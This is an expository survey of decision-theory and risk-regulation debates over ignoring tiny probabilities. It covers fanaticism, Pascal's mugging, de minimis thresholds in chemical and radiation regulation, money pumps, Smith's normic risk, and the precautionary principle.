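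Fanatics must rank a St. Petersburg ticket above every prize it could pay, if the prizes are lives or anything else whose value has no limit. However many lives a ticket won, they would want to trade them for a new ticket, so they too can know in advance that any result will change their minds. Barrett concludes that some of the objections to moderates apply to everybody. He adds that, on a few modest assumptions, fanatics must also prefer any chance of an infinite good, however small, to any finite good for certain. Wilkinson accepts Pascal's wager when the stakes are moral. He hopes that fanatics could still resist a mugger, who is trying to exploit them, but admits he has no concrete proposal.

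Moderates must also decide which small probabilities to ignore. Tarsney points out that in most real cases, no outcome is very unlikely. A voter's candidate may have a 50 per cent chance of winning, which one more vote raises by a tiny amount. Ignoring the tails changes nothing here, because winning and losing are both quite probable. Barrett favours ignoring tiny chances of *making* an enormous difference. On this rule, the donor would reject the mythical substance even if there were already a 1 per cent chance that a billion billion billion people would live without his help.

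That captures what most people dislike about fanaticism, but following it may lead a person back to where he started. Imagine a wheel with 1,000 equally likely slots, each of which awards 2,000 years of happy life. Somebody offers to add one year to every slot and take 1,000 years from slot 1. A person who ignores chances of one in 1,000 accepts, since he will almost certainly gain a year. The next offer does the same but takes the 1,000 years from slot 2. After 1,000 such offers, every slot has gained 1,000 years and lost 1,000, so the wheel is as it was at the start, even though he considered every change an improvement. Tarsney proves a general version of this result and thinks it rules out the most thorough forms of moderation. A moderate could answer that one should judge the whole series of offers together, but then he must give weight to the small chances he wanted to ignore.

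Tarsney (2026), in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, takes a position between the two camps, arguing that rational people can differ in how much weight they give to tiny chances of enormous outcomes. They can, for instance, have bounded utility or leave some comparisons between safe options and long shots undecided. But it is irrational to be fanatical without limit or to insist that a small enough change in probability never matters.

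In practice he leaves less freedom than this suggests, at least for people who value all lives impartially and add them up. He puts the background uncertainty at billions of human lives or more, because nobody knows how many people and animals have lived or how good their lives were. Under his assumptions, someone who could save one life for certain would have to prefer a long shot at an astronomically large benefit if its chance of success were above about one in a billion. At HSE's valuation, £50 is worth about 0.00003 of a life. If the man with the wallet cares only about the total value in the world, he would likewise have to hand it over unless he thought the threat less likely than about one in 33 trillion.

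## Whether a threshold is arbitrary and how small risks add up

Buffon ignored chances below about one in 10,000, while Monton would ignore only those below about one in two quadrillion. The Marquis de Condorcet, a mathematician of Buffon's time, chose one in 144,768. Critics take these differences as a sign that every threshold is arbitrary. They argue that a threshold has to be an exact number, that nothing makes one number right and a slightly different one wrong, and that nobody should go unprotected because of an arbitrary number.

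Anyone who wants to keep a threshold has to deny at least one of these claims. In 2002 the philosopher Martin Peterson, who applies the threshold to probability alone, considered ways to decide where to set it. Lundgren and Stefánsson describe three that he rejected.

### Fixed numbers, undetectable deaths and nature

The simplest proposal is to set a numerical threshold, such as a lifetime risk of one in a million. Peterson asked why an official should then ignore a risk of 1 in a million but not one of 1.00001 in a million. The figure's origin doesn't justify it either, since the FDA arrived at it by revising a number that Mantel had chosen arbitrarily.

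Other writers suggested ignoring a risk if scientists could never establish whether it had harmed anyone. Peterson answered with an example from Hansson's *The Moral Significance of Indetectable Effects* (1999). In it, three substances each raise a person's chance of death by half a percentage point. If 1,000 people take each one, each substance kills about five of them, but investigators can learn very different things about those deaths.

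| Substance | Chance of death without it | Chance of death with it | What investigators can establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Almost 0 | 0.5% | Who the five victims were |
| B | 1% | 1.5% | That about 15 people died instead of 10, but not which five the substance killed |
| C | 10% | 10.5% | Nothing, because the usual number of deaths varies too much |

Without substance C, about 100 of the 1,000 people would die, and chance would often move that number up or down by ten, so five more deaths would go unnoticed. An official who ignored undetectable risks would therefore ban A and permit C, although they are equally deadly. He would also give the least protection to the people already at greatest risk.

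Adler adds that a court needs proof of what caused a death before it can punish anyone, but a regulator is trying to prevent the death. The harm from large risks can also be impossible to trace. If two factories each give a neighbour a one in ten chance of cancer and he falls ill, nobody may be able to tell which factory was responsible.

Alvin Weinberg, a nuclear physicist, suggested another threshold: regulators need to worry about a man-made exposure only when it exceeds the natural one, according to the National Academies. The National Academies' *Science and Its Limits* describes a stricter version for radiation, which would ignore doses smaller than the standard deviation of the natural background. The standard deviation was about a fifth of the average, or 20 millirems a year.

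Peterson objected that some natural risks are serious, such as radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground. Many industrial chemicals have no natural level to compare them with. Bearing one risk also doesn't show that people ought to bear another of the same size. Under the NRC's assumption about radiation and cancer, 20 millirems a year for 70 years adds about one in 1,400 to a person's chance of dying of cancer.

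The radiation proposal also has an odd consequence, which is that discovering people already receive more natural radiation would raise the limit on man-made radiation. Estimates of the average American's natural dose later rose from about 100 millirems a year to about 300, mainly because scientists began to count radon. A limit of one-fifth of the average would have risen from 20 millirems to 60, and regulators would have allowed three times as much man-made radiation.

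### A vague limit

Peterson answered that the limit exists but is vague, like the limit between a short man and a tall one. Nobody can say exactly where tallness begins, yet everybody agrees that a seven-foot man is tall. Similarly, a lifetime risk of one in a trillion is clearly negligible, but people cannot agree about one in a million because it is a borderline case.

An official who must approve or ban a borderline substance still needs a cutoff. Defenders of exact thresholds can point out that the law often draws sharp lines through vague matters. A driver at 56 miles an hour is hardly more dangerous than one at 55, and a person of 34 might make a better president than one of 35. Legislators choose a number anyway, because arguing over each driver's safety or each candidate's maturity would be worse.

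Adler thinks risk thresholds lack the main advantage of these rules. A police officer can measure a car's speed, and a birth certificate shows a candidate's age. Checking whether a substance's risk is below one in a million requires reviewing a long calculation full of disputable assumptions. For the cattle drug discussed earlier, changing the curve assumed at low doses changed the virtually safe dose by a factor of about 4,500. An exact threshold therefore restrains an official who wants a particular result less than a speed limit restrains a driver.

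The comparison with speed limits also justifies only small differences between thresholds. Regulators disagree about whether the threshold for ignoring a lifetime cancer risk should be one in 10,000 or one in a million, a difference of a factor of 100. Lowering a speed limit of 55 miles an hour by the same factor would make it about half a mile an hour.

Lundgren and Stefánsson's deeper objection to Peterson's limit is that it cannot be the same for every population. If 10^20 people each ran his "clearly negligible" risk of one in a trillion, about 100 million of them would die. In a village of 100 people, even a lifetime risk of one in 10,000 per person would most likely kill nobody. The limit therefore has to depend on how many people bear the risk, so somebody has to decide which people to count together.

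### One death spread over many towns

Suppose a preservative gives everyone who eats it a one-in-a-million lifetime risk of fatal cancer, and officials ignore risks of that size if they affect 10,000 people or fewer. A country of five million is divided into 500 towns of 10,000 people. If each town decides for itself, its officials expect 0.01 deaths and ignore the risk. But the country as a whole can expect five deaths, and the chance that at least one person dies is more than 99 per cent.

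Lundgren and Stefánsson conclude that officials should not apply a de minimis rule locally, because they could ignore a death that is almost certain. But to apply it to the whole population, the regulator would have to consider people not yet born who will eat the preservative, and other chemicals that companies will introduce in the meantime. No regulator knows enough to do this. And if officials may choose whether to count by town or by country, they can pick whichever gives the answer they want.

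Officials who use expected value can't predict the future either, but they can decide locally without going so badly wrong. At HSE's valuation of £1.65 million per death prevented, each town would pay up to £16,500 to avoid its 0.01 expected deaths. If a safer preservative cost each town £1,000, all 500 would buy it without needing to know what the others were doing, and the country would spend £500,000 to prevent five deaths. With the threshold, all 500 would keep the dangerous preservative.

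The philosopher Derek Parfit discussed a similar mistake in ethics. People tend to think that an act's effects on others cannot make it wrong if they are too small to notice, even when thousands of such acts together do serious harm. Shrader-Frechette (1987) argues that probabilistic risk assessment deals with such cases better than Parfit's theory does. An analyst can multiply a tiny risk by the number of people who bear it, whether or not any of them could perceive the harm.

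### A thousand small risks to one person

Small risks also add up for a single person. If somebody encounters 1,000 substances and each has an independent one in a million chance of killing him, his chance of surviving them all is 0.999999 to the power of 1,000, or about 0.999. His risk of death is therefore about one in 1,000, but an official who assessed each substance separately could dismiss every one of them.

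The National Academies worried about drinking water that contains hundreds of chemicals, each with a cancer risk of no more than one in 10 million a year. With 300 such chemicals at that limit, the total risk would be about one in 33,000 a year, or one in 480 over 70 years. The yearly total is 30 times the risk that HSE calls broadly acceptable, even though each chemical alone poses a tenth of that risk. The Academies were less concerned about a single chemical that reaches people through air, water and food, because one or two of these routes usually account for most of the exposure.

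An agency can limit the total risk, such as the risk from everything a factory releases or everything in a town's water, or set a stricter limit for each source when it expects many. The FDA's levels for food additives are lower than those experts have proposed for radiation, partly because people encounter far more additives than sources of radiation. British officials similarly divided one overall limit among 100 possible failures when they wrote the aviation standard.

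These methods require someone to track all the risks that make up the total. The operator of a nuclear plant can add up the risks from the accident sequences that might damage its core, because they all happen in one plant. But nobody has a complete list of the chemicals that a family breathes, drinks and eats. If an agency divides a total risk of one in 10,000 equally among 1,000 chemicals, each may contribute one in 10 million, and the agency must lower that share whenever a new chemical comes on the market.

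Equal shares can also waste money. Gaylor and Chen, in *Reduction of Health Risk of Mixtures*, propose estimating how each chemical's risk would fall as a company spent more on reducing it, then dividing a fixed budget to minimise the total risk. They assume that small risks can be added together. Suppose a town's water contains one chemical with a lifetime risk of 2 in a million, which would cost £10 million to halve, and another with a risk of 0.9 in a million, which a £100,000 filter would remove. Officials with a threshold of one in a million would work on the first and ignore the second. With Gaylor and Chen's method, they would buy the filter first, since it removes almost as much risk for a hundredth of the money.

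### Saving time, and knowing enough

Adler considers several moral theories and finds little reason in any of them for a perfectly rational, conscientious official to use a threshold. This includes theories of individual rights, even though a tiny risk hardly seems to wrong anyone. In his example, someone plays Russian roulette with another person for fun, using a bomb that has a one in 10 million chance of exploding, and the low probability is no excuse if the bomb does explode.

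But real officials have limited time, and a threshold can save some of it. Suppose an agency has 1,000 chemicals to examine. A quick check costs £10,000 per chemical and a full analysis costs £500,000. If the quick check clears 900 of them, the agency spends £60 million instead of £500 million. At HSE's valuation of a prevented death, the £440 million saved is worth as much as preventing about 267 deaths.

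Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how many preventable deaths the agency overlooks. If each of the 900 chemicals gave 70 million people a one-in-a-million lifetime risk of death, together they would cause 63,000 deaths. The true number could be far lower, because few chemicals reach everyone and the risk estimates are deliberately cautious. Many of the deaths might also be too expensive to prevent. To learn how many it could prevent at a reasonable cost, the agency would have to do the full analyses it was trying to avoid.

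Adler sees this as a general problem for rules that save effort. He thinks some thresholds are probably justified, but that neither decision theory nor moral philosophy yet offers a workable way to tell which. An agency could still get some evidence about its own threshold by fully analysing 20 of the cleared chemicals, chosen at random. If several turned out to be dangerous and cheap to control, it would know that the threshold was too high.

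Mumpower is more optimistic and expects a de minimis strategy to be helpful or harmless in most cases, but he warns that the actual threshold can end up far from the official one. In the example of the 1,000 substances, the official threshold is one in a million, but the person bears a total risk of one in 1,000. Mumpower therefore wants officials to judge any such strategy by the whole portfolio of risks it leaves people with. Lundgren and Stefánsson reply that the rule saves officials little work if they have to assess the whole portfolio. Their objection seems too strong if a rough check every few years would be enough.

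In *On the foundation and use of the de minimis principle*, Aven and Seif (2022) defend the principle by considering uncertainty as well as probability. For instance, officials could ignore a risk with a low estimated probability only if strong knowledge supported the estimate. The same probability can reflect very different knowledge. Suppose one coin is known to be fair, while another has either two heads or two tails and nobody knows which. The chance of heads on the next toss is 50 per cent for both, but people can be much more confident in that figure for the fair coin.

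A knowledge condition would stop officials from calling the untested solvent's risk negligible merely because they had no evidence of harm, when it might kill one worker in 50 or one in 50 million. But well-understood risks would still add up. If scientists knew for certain that the preservative's risk was one in a million, the 500 towns together would still ignore five expected deaths. Lundgren and Stefánsson had already argued that their dilemma arises at every level of confidence for which officials set a threshold. Their reply to Aven and Seif, *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?* (2022), clarifies that argument.

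### The chance of disaster and the chance of preventing it

Officials also have to decide which probability to compare with the threshold. American engineers have designed many levees for the "100-year flood", a level that water has a 1 per cent chance of exceeding in any year. They ignore higher floods, although there is a 26 per cent chance of at least one within 30 years. Adler counts this as a de minimis rule about the probability of the disaster itself. For carcinogens, by contrast, regulators usually compare only the risk that a substance adds with the threshold.

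These probabilities differ most when many people are trying to prevent the same disaster. In *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, Kosonen (2023) considers this problem for longtermism, the view that the far-future effects of our actions matter most morally. She argues that a longtermist who ignores very small probabilities still has reason to try to prevent human extinction, and responds to three arguments against this.

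One argument is that extinction is too unlikely to worry about. Kosonen replies that published estimates for the next century are above any reasonable threshold. Whether a risk falls below the threshold also depends on how narrowly someone describes the danger. Extinction by an asteroid on 4 January 2055 has a minute probability, while extinction by some pandemic this century has a much larger one. Ignoring only the very best and very worst outcomes avoids this difficulty, but Kosonen thinks people who do this would still have to consider extinction, because she sees a real chance of something worse, a future with more suffering than happiness.

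Another argument is that the future looks much smaller if one ignores unlikely possibilities such as settling other planets. An online *Summary* of the paper gives her figures for a donation of $10,000. The money could save 2.5 lives through the Against Malaria Foundation, or reduce the chance of extinction this century by the amounts below. Dividing 2.5 by each reduction gives the number of future lives there would have to be for reducing extinction risk to save as many people on average.

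| Use of $10,000 | Reduction in the chance of extinction | Future lives needed to match malaria work |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 1 in 10 billion | 25 billion |
| Preventing pandemics | 1 in 50 trillion | 125 trillion |
| Detecting asteroids | 1 in 33,000 trillion | 82,500 trillion |

If the population stays at 11 billion, people live for 80 years and humanity lasts another 87,000 years, about 12 trillion people will live in the future. That would be enough to favour AI safety over malaria work, but not pandemic prevention or asteroid detection. Pandemic prevention would also be favoured over malaria work if humanity lasted a million years, and asteroid detection would be if it lasted a billion.

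But these comparisons count chances as small as one in 33,000 trillion, which somebody who ignores small probabilities may refuse to count. This leads to the argument that a donor should ignore the risk of extinction because his money will almost certainly make no difference to whether it happens. Kosonen replies with the example of an asteroid heading for Earth. Suppose, for illustration, that 6,000 rockets, each with a different operator, each have a one in 2,000 chance of deflecting it. If the operators ignore chances below one in 1,000, nobody launches and everyone dies. If they all launch, the chance that at least one rocket succeeds is 95 per cent. Kosonen concludes that people plausibly ought to consider what they can achieve together.

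For AI safety, she assumes that $1 billion would reduce the chance of extinction by one in 100,000. A $10,000 donation is one 100,000th of that sum, so it would reduce the chance by one in 10 billion. That is well below most proposed thresholds, while the reduction from the joint effort is above many of them. Some chances stay below most thresholds even when donors are considered as a group. If a million donors each had one chance in a billion billion of success, their joint chance would still be only one in a trillion.

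A commenter on the *Summary* asked why a donor who cares only about results should consider the group, since he controls only his own money. One answer is that he should follow the rule that would have the best results if everyone followed it. Another comes from evidential decision theory, in which a person treats his choice as evidence of what similar people will choose. The commenter found neither fully convincing. He doubted that donors' choices were connected closely enough, unless one also counted similar beings across a vast multiverse.

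The case for judging actions together is stronger when one person controls all of them. Suppose a driver has a one in a million chance of dying for every 500 miles he travels. If he ignores any risk below one in a million, he will not wear a seat belt on trips shorter than 500 miles. Yet over 500,000 miles his risk of death is one in 1,000, and wearing a belt would remove a good part of that risk. He should judge the policy of wearing a belt by its total effect rather than decide trip by trip.

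A regulator is in much the same position as the driver. An agency that ignores one-in-a-million risks from 1,000 chemicals has adopted a policy, and it can ask whether the total risk is small enough. A donor can also consider his giving over a lifetime, but the total effect may still be too small to count. If he gave $10,000 a year to AI safety for 40 years, he would reduce the chance of extinction by about one in 250 million on Kosonen's figures, which is below a threshold of one in a million. Under Monton's threshold, even his first donation would count.

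## Whether ignoring small probabilities is consistent

Critics argue that a person who followed a threshold would make conflicting choices, even if everyone agreed on the threshold and on which actions to judge together. Some of the conflicts come from how the person describes the outcomes, and others appear only over a series of choices.

### Blue and brown asbestos

*Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis Principle?* (Lundgren and Stefánsson, 2023) shows that when someone ignores small probabilities, his decision can depend on how he lists the dangers. In its example, a man wants to drill into a wall to hang a painting. One in 10,000 houses built in the same area and period as his has asbestos in the walls. Half of those have blue asbestos and half have brown, which is equally harmful. The man ignores any chance below one in 15,000. If he lists the two kinds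 separately, each has a chance of one in 20,000, so he ignores both and drills. If he lists "asbestos" once, its chance is one in 10,000 and he has to consider it.

Philosophers call this the *disjunction problem*, because "blue or brown" (a disjunction) is more probable than either of its parts. Expected value doesn't have this problem, since two chances of one in 20,000 count for as much as one chance of one in 10,000.

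The man could always use the most detailed description. But drilling might release any of millions of slightly different mixtures of dust, each very unlikely. He would then ignore every outcome, including the harmless ones. The remaining probabilities would add up to zero, so the rule would require dividing by zero.

It seems better to group outcomes by how good or bad they are, which would put blue and brown asbestos together. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, finds that this works in most cases. As an exception, she imagines a dart that pays a different prize for every point on the board. The chance of hitting any exact point is zero, so any threshold, however low, would have the thrower ignore every prize. Such cases may be rare in practice. A more ordinary difficulty is that if blue asbestos were slightly worse than brown, the two would become separate outcomes again.

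The version of the rule that cuts off only the extremes does better here. The man starts by ignoring the worst outcome, blue asbestos, but he must then count brown asbestos, because the combined chance of the two is above his threshold. He still treats asbestos as half as likely as it is, but he can't ignore the danger entirely just by describing it in more detail.

Cibinel (2023), in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting*, argues that all such solutions have a serious drawback. In some lotteries every outcome is unlikely, and ignoring them all would be absurd, so anyone who discounts small probabilities needs a procedure for choosing which outcomes to keep. He claims that every procedure either gives fanatical verdicts, as bad as those the threshold was supposed to prevent, or produces cyclic preferences.

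A procedure for ignoring small probabilities could become fanatical if it lowers its threshold whenever every outcome falls below it. Suppose a mugger offers a £50 ticket with a one-in-a-billion chance of a trillion trillion years of happy life. The buyer ignores the prize and refuses. The mugger then changes the ticket so that each losing number costs the buyer a slightly different amount, all close to £50. Every outcome is now as unlikely as the prize, so the threshold drops, the prize counts again and the procedure requires the buyer to pay.

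Cibinel means his dilemma to apply also to the version that cuts off the extremes. That version gives each option a single score, so its rankings cannot be circular. If he is right that the dilemma applies to it, its problem must be fanaticism.

### Two playground paints

In an example from Lundgren and Stefánsson, a risk analyst has to rank paints for a playground by their effects on health alone. Two paints are identical except that one can cause cancer in children with a very rare condition. If the chance that such a child will use the playground is below the threshold, an analyst who follows the rule must rank the paints as equally good.

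This violates *statewise dominance*, the principle that one option is better than another if it turns out at least as well in every possible state of the world and better in at least one. The safer paint turns out better if a child with the condition comes to play and just as well otherwise. Lundgren and Stefánsson think no good rule for handling risk should violate this principle, which is hard to dispute when the safer paint costs no more.

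An analyst could use ignored risks to break ties, first comparing the paints while leaving out the tiny cancer risk and then, on finding them equal, choosing the one that doesn't carry it. Kosonen shows that even with this tie-breaker, the rule can still prefer a dominated option. In her example, a machine picks a number from 1 to 100 and a player ignores any outcome with a probability below 3 per cent.

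| Number picked | Option A pays | Option B pays |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 49 | $10 | $10 |
| 50 | $10 | $100 |
| 51 | $100 | $100 |
| 52 to 100 | Nothing | Nothing |

Option B pays more than A if the machine picks 50 and the same otherwise. The player ignores the $100 prize in both options because its chance is only 1 per cent in A and 2 per cent in B. That leaves A with 50 winning numbers out of 99, for an average of $5.05, and B with 49 out of 98, for an average of $5, so she prefers A. The tie-breaker doesn't apply because the options aren't tied.

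She makes this mistake because she drops one number from A and two from B. She could instead ignore unlikely *states*, which means dropping the same numbers from both options. If she dropped 50 and 51 from both, A and B would tie, and the tie-breaker would correctly favour B.

She would then have to decide which numbers to group as one state. Kosonen considers grouping numbers that make no difference to the payoffs of the options being compared. With a threshold of 2 per cent, this gives strange results for three other options.

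| Number picked | Option C pays | Option D pays | Option E pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000 | $10 | $1,000 |
| 2 | $1,000 | $10 | $1 |
| 3 to 100 | Nothing | $10 | $1 |

When the player compares C with D, the numbers 1 and 2 form one state. Its probability is 2 per cent, just enough to count, so she prefers C, which pays $20 on average. When she compares D with E, she ignores the number 1 and prefers D. But when she compares E with C, the numbers 1 and 2 have different results and become separate states. She ignores both and prefers E, which pays $1 where C pays nothing. Her preferences therefore form a cycle, with C preferred to D, D to E, and E to C.

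She could compare all three options at once, and would then ignore 1 and 2 throughout and choose D. But if somebody then withdrew E, which she didn't want anyway, she would switch from D to C.

Kosonen finds that more careful versions of the rule, including the one that cuts off the extremes, avoid both the dominated choices and the circular preferences. They have a different weakness when a person makes a series of choices.

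### Paying for what one already has

A *money pump* is a series of trades that a person willingly accepts and that is certain to leave them worse off. People with circular preferences are easy to exploit this way. The player holding E would pay a cent to exchange it for D, another to exchange D for C, and a third to get E back.

Kosonen describes a money pump that works without circular preferences. Suppose, for illustration, that a woman ignores chances below 1 per cent and holds a free ticket with a 1.5 per cent chance of winning $100. She knows that if she wins, a dealer will offer to exchange her $100 for a coin toss that pays $1,000 or nothing. She also knows she will accept, because a 50 per cent chance is far above her threshold and the toss is worth $500 on average.

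Before the draw, the dealer makes another offer. For 25 cents, he will replace her ticket with one that has the same chance of winning $100 but does not come with the coin toss. She reasons as follows:

1. If she keeps the original ticket, she will end up taking the coin toss, so she really has a 0.75 per cent chance of $1,000.
2. That chance is below her threshold, so the original ticket is worth nothing to her.
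3. The new ticket has a 1.5 per cent chance of $100, which she does count, so it is worth $1.50, or $1.25 after the fee.

She pays the 25 cents. But she could have had the same chance of $100 for free by keeping her ticket and turning down the coin toss. A person who maximises expected winnings would have refused the dealer's first offer, because the original ticket with the coin toss is worth $7.50.

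The woman's preferences violate an axiom of expected utility theory called *independence*. Someone who prefers one prize to another should also prefer a given chance of the first to the same chance of the second, if everything else is equal. She prefers the coin toss to $100, but she would rather have a 1.5 per cent chance of $100 than a 1.5 per cent chance of the coin toss.

She could avoid the loss by resolving in advance to refuse the coin toss. That seems sensible here, but Kosonen thinks the same policy would be disastrous in another case. Suppose the woman has a 98 per cent chance of gaining a cent and a 2 per cent chance of being offered a gamble, which she may decline when it comes up. The gamble has a 49 per cent chance of terrible harm and otherwise pays a cent. Beforehand, the overall chance of harm is 0.98 per cent, so she ignores it and plans to take the gamble. If the gamble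 comes up and she sticks to her plan, she accepts a 49 per cent chance of terrible harm for a chance to gain a cent.

Kosonen tries several other policies. A person who ignores later choices would keep the original ticket, but a dealer could exploit that habit with a different series of offers. A person might also refuse ever to pay for something they could keep for free. This policy defeats the first dealer, but in a variant with three choices the person pays more than necessary.

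It's fair to reply that a mugger can also exploit people who maximise expected utility, if their utility has no upper limit. But those people at least get a tiny chance of a huge prize, whereas the woman pays and gets nothing.

Kosonen is less worried by a money pump in which the threshold user also gets something. Suppose the woman has a 0.999 per cent chance of winning $1 million. She values this chance at nothing but would pay thousands of dollars to raise it to exactly 1 per cent, although the increase adds only $10 to her expected winnings. A defender could reduce the jump in value by gradually lowering the weight of probabilities just above the threshold. Kosonen considers this a partial solution, since a larger prize can make up for the lower weight.

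### A lottery that may kill someone

The rule's treatment of random draws also causes a moral problem. Suppose a woman wants painkillers for a friend's headache. She can drive to the pharmacy, with a small chance of killing someone on the way, or she can buy them from a man who first draws a ticket from a barrel and kills an innocent person if he draws the marked one. The barrel holds two million tickets, and she ignores chances below one in a million, so she ignores the chance that he will kill someone.

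She therefore ignores the possible death in both cases. If the man charges a penny less than the pharmacy, she should buy from him under the rule. Most people would drive to the pharmacy but would never agree to the lottery, however many tickets it had.

This *lottery problem* is awkward for expected value too. Suppose the drive has a one in 100 million chance of killing someone. British regulators value preventing a death at £1.65 million, which puts the cost of the lottery's extra risk at about 81p. A person who maximises expected value would therefore reject the lottery if it saved a penny but accept it if it saved £1. If the lottery had a billion tickets, it would be safer than the drive, and they would accept it to save a penny.

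A defender of the threshold could explain the refusal without changing the theory of risk, by holding that it is wrong to set up a possible killing, however unlikely the death. The threshold would still apply to ordinary dangers, but probability alone would no longer determine which risks a person may ignore.

### Ignoring what would need a special explanation

The philosopher Martin Smith defends a different test for which outcomes to ignore in *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory*. He excludes outcomes based on their *normic risk*, which depends on how much special explanation an outcome would need, given the evidence. He still uses probability to weigh the rest.

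An unlikely outcome can still be normal if it needs no special explanation. Lundgren and Stefánsson quote Smith's example of a bus ride that normally takes no more than 20 minutes. If it takes longer, something must have gone wrong, such as a breakdown or roadworks. But a poker player who loses with three of a kind has been unlucky, and the opponent's better hand needs no special explanation.

In Smith's theory, every possibility has a rank. The most normal ones have rank 0, and possibilities that need more explanation have higher ranks. A person chooses a limit, ignores every possibility with a higher rank, and then proceeds as in ordinary small-probability discounting. Smith permits people to ignore these possibilities but doesn't require it, so they may also use ordinary expected utility.

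The rank of "blue or brown asbestos" is the lower of the two separate ranks, because explaining how either kind came to be there is enough to explain the asbestos. If asbestos is normal enough to count, at least one of the two kinds must count as well. The man with the drill therefore cannot split a danger he has to consider into parts and ignore all of them, however finely he describes the outcomes. A more detailed description can still make a difference, for example if he leaves out brown asbestos because it would need more explanation than blue.

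The theory also fits what most people think about the deadly lottery. The man must draw some ticket, and the marked one needs no more explanation than any other, so every ticket has rank 0 and the possible death counts however many tickets there are. A fatal crash on a short drive would mean that something had gone wrong, such as the brakes failing or a pedestrian running into the road, so the driver may be able to ignore that risk. The mugger's nuclear threat would need even more explanation.

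Kosonen's money pump fails against someone following Smith's rule if it uses only random draws, because that person would not ignore any of them. But a dealer could replace the draws with independent breakdowns. Suppose a person takes into account a possibility that requires one breakdown but ignores one that requires two. A prize that depends on two breakdowns is worth nothing to that person at first, but it gains value once the first breakdown happens. The dealer could exploit this change as in Kosonen's original pump, unless the person used ordinary expected utility.

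A more practical weakness is that normic risks do not accumulate. Suppose 20 supports hold up the roof of an earthquake-damaged building, and the roof will collapse if any of them fails. Engineers have tested every support, so a failure would need a special explanation. If each support still has an independent one in 100 chance of failing, the chance of a collapse is about 18 per cent. But the collapse needs no more explanation than the failure of one support, so a resident whose limit allowed him to ignore that failure could also ignore the collapse.

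### Diseases, radon and a trip to the shops

Lundgren and Stefánsson reject Smith's test for three reasons. The first is that Smith's rule also ranks the two playground paints as equal if the cancer occurs only in children with an extremely abnormal condition.

Smith suggests either accepting the result, since a person who may ignore the condition may also treat the paints as equally good, or breaking ties by ordinary expected utility. The tie-break works better for him than for the player in Kosonen's example, because Smith leaves out the same states for every option. A dominated option can then at best tie with the option that dominates it, and it loses the tie-break. However, he needs to fix the list of states before comparing the options.

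The second objection is that an abnormal danger may be easy to avoid. Diseases such as diabetes and hypothyroidism are abnormal by definition, but doctors can treat them at low cost, and nobody should ignore them just because they are abnormal. Smith answers that abnormality depends on the evidence. Someone planning a trip abroad may ignore the possibility of early Lyme disease if he has no symptoms and knows of no tick bite. If he finds a bite, the disease would need less explanation, and if he develops a rash, good health would need more explanation. In either case he might have to take the disease into account.

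The last objection is that the worst outcomes may be the most abnormal. Radon can seep out of some building materials, usually in small amounts. Lundgren and Stefánsson argue that extreme levels are more abnormal and more dangerous, so following the rule could mean ignoring the most dangerous levels. Smith replies that a low average does not make a high level in one building hard to explain. A high level would be hard to explain if somebody had thoroughly tested the materials and found them safe.

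He also denies that people must always consider extreme dangers. Suppose he is choosing between two grocers, and the route to the nearer, cheaper one passes some diplomatic buildings. He could conceivably crash into an envoy's car, disrupt urgent negotiations and indirectly cause a nuclear war. If he counted this possibility, it might outweigh everything else, and he would go to the farther, more expensive shop. He thinks ignoring the possibility is more sensible.

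Smith's answer about radon is convincing, but evidence does not settle every such case. Lundgren and Stefánsson also worry about harms that are abnormal yet quite likely, such as the collapse of the damaged building. The resident may know the test results for all 20 supports and still face an 18 per cent chance of collapse. Smith's theory lets the resident choose a stricter limit for that decision. But Lundgren and Stefánsson object that if people may adjust the limit to suit each case, the rule does not help them decide what to consider.

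### Ideal reasoners and working rules

Most of these objections concern what a perfectly rational person would do. Lundgren and Stefánsson conclude that such a person would not treat risks differently just because they fall below a threshold. Kosonen likewise thinks the problems undermine discounting small probabilities as a theory of rational choice, though rejecting it leaves the older problem of fanaticism. Smith thinks ignoring small risks can be rational even when it saves no effort, and disagrees with the common view that people do it mainly to save effort.

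An agency has less reason to worry about some of the objections. With a threshold of one in a million, the dealer's scheme would need a ticket with a 1.5 in a million chance of winning $1 million, followed by a coin toss for $10 million, to earn him just 25 cents. Regulators are unlikely to meet such a dealer and much more likely to meet a manufacturer who lists ten similar compounds separately so that each falls below the limit. An agency can prevent this by fixing its categories in advance, for example by setting one limit for all kinds of asbestos.

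Fixed categories would also let an agency combine Smith's test with a limit on total probability. The agency could then ignore a danger only if it was very improbable and would need a special explanation if it occurred. Without fixed categories, this combination fails in theory, because someone could keep dividing a danger into smaller parts until each part passed the probability test. Aircraft regulators already do something similar, since their exemption for extremely improbable failures covers combinations of failures but not single ones.

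The tie-breaking rule is also easy to adopt, and it would settle the choice between the playground paints at no cost, but options are seldom exactly equal. Suppose the safer paint costs £1 more, and the other gives each of 1,000 children a one in 10 million chance of fatal cancer. The cheaper paint would then cause an expected 0.0001 deaths, which would be worth £165 to prevent at the British valuation. Because the paints no longer tie, an analyst who ignored the cancer risk would still buy the cheaper one.

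An agency could avoid this by telling analysts to remove even a tiny risk when doing so costs very little, as British regulators do for risks they call broadly acceptable. The threshold would then save less time than intended.

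## How a de minimis limit restrains precaution

Under a precautionary principle, people should act against a serious danger before anyone has proved it is real. Its supporters have in mind harms that would be irreversible if governments waited for proof.

In the common example of asbestos, it was often too late to prevent severe harm by the time scientists had established that it causes lung disease. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* quotes two well-known versions of the precautionary principle. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed not to use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to delay cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. About 35 scientists, lawyers, officials and environmentalists at the 1998 Wingspread conference went further, calling for precautions against any threat of harm to health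 or the environment, even if scientists had not fully established cause and effect.

Many defenders of the precautionary principle think they need a de minimis rule, even though such a rule seems to work against the principle because it requires officials to leave some dangers alone.

### Conceivable catastrophes on both sides

The philosopher Neil Manson objected to a version of the precautionary principle that he called the "catastrophe principle", which requires precautions whenever an activity could conceivably cause a catastrophe. *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* (Turner and Hartzell, 2004) explains his objection by comparing the principle with Pascal's wager, the argument behind Pascal's mugging. Pascal in effect recommended Christian belief as a precaution against eternal suffering. But for all anyone knows, God rewards people who follow the evidence and punishes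 those who believe only to protect themselves. The mere possibility of eternal suffering would then be as much a reason not to believe as a reason to believe.

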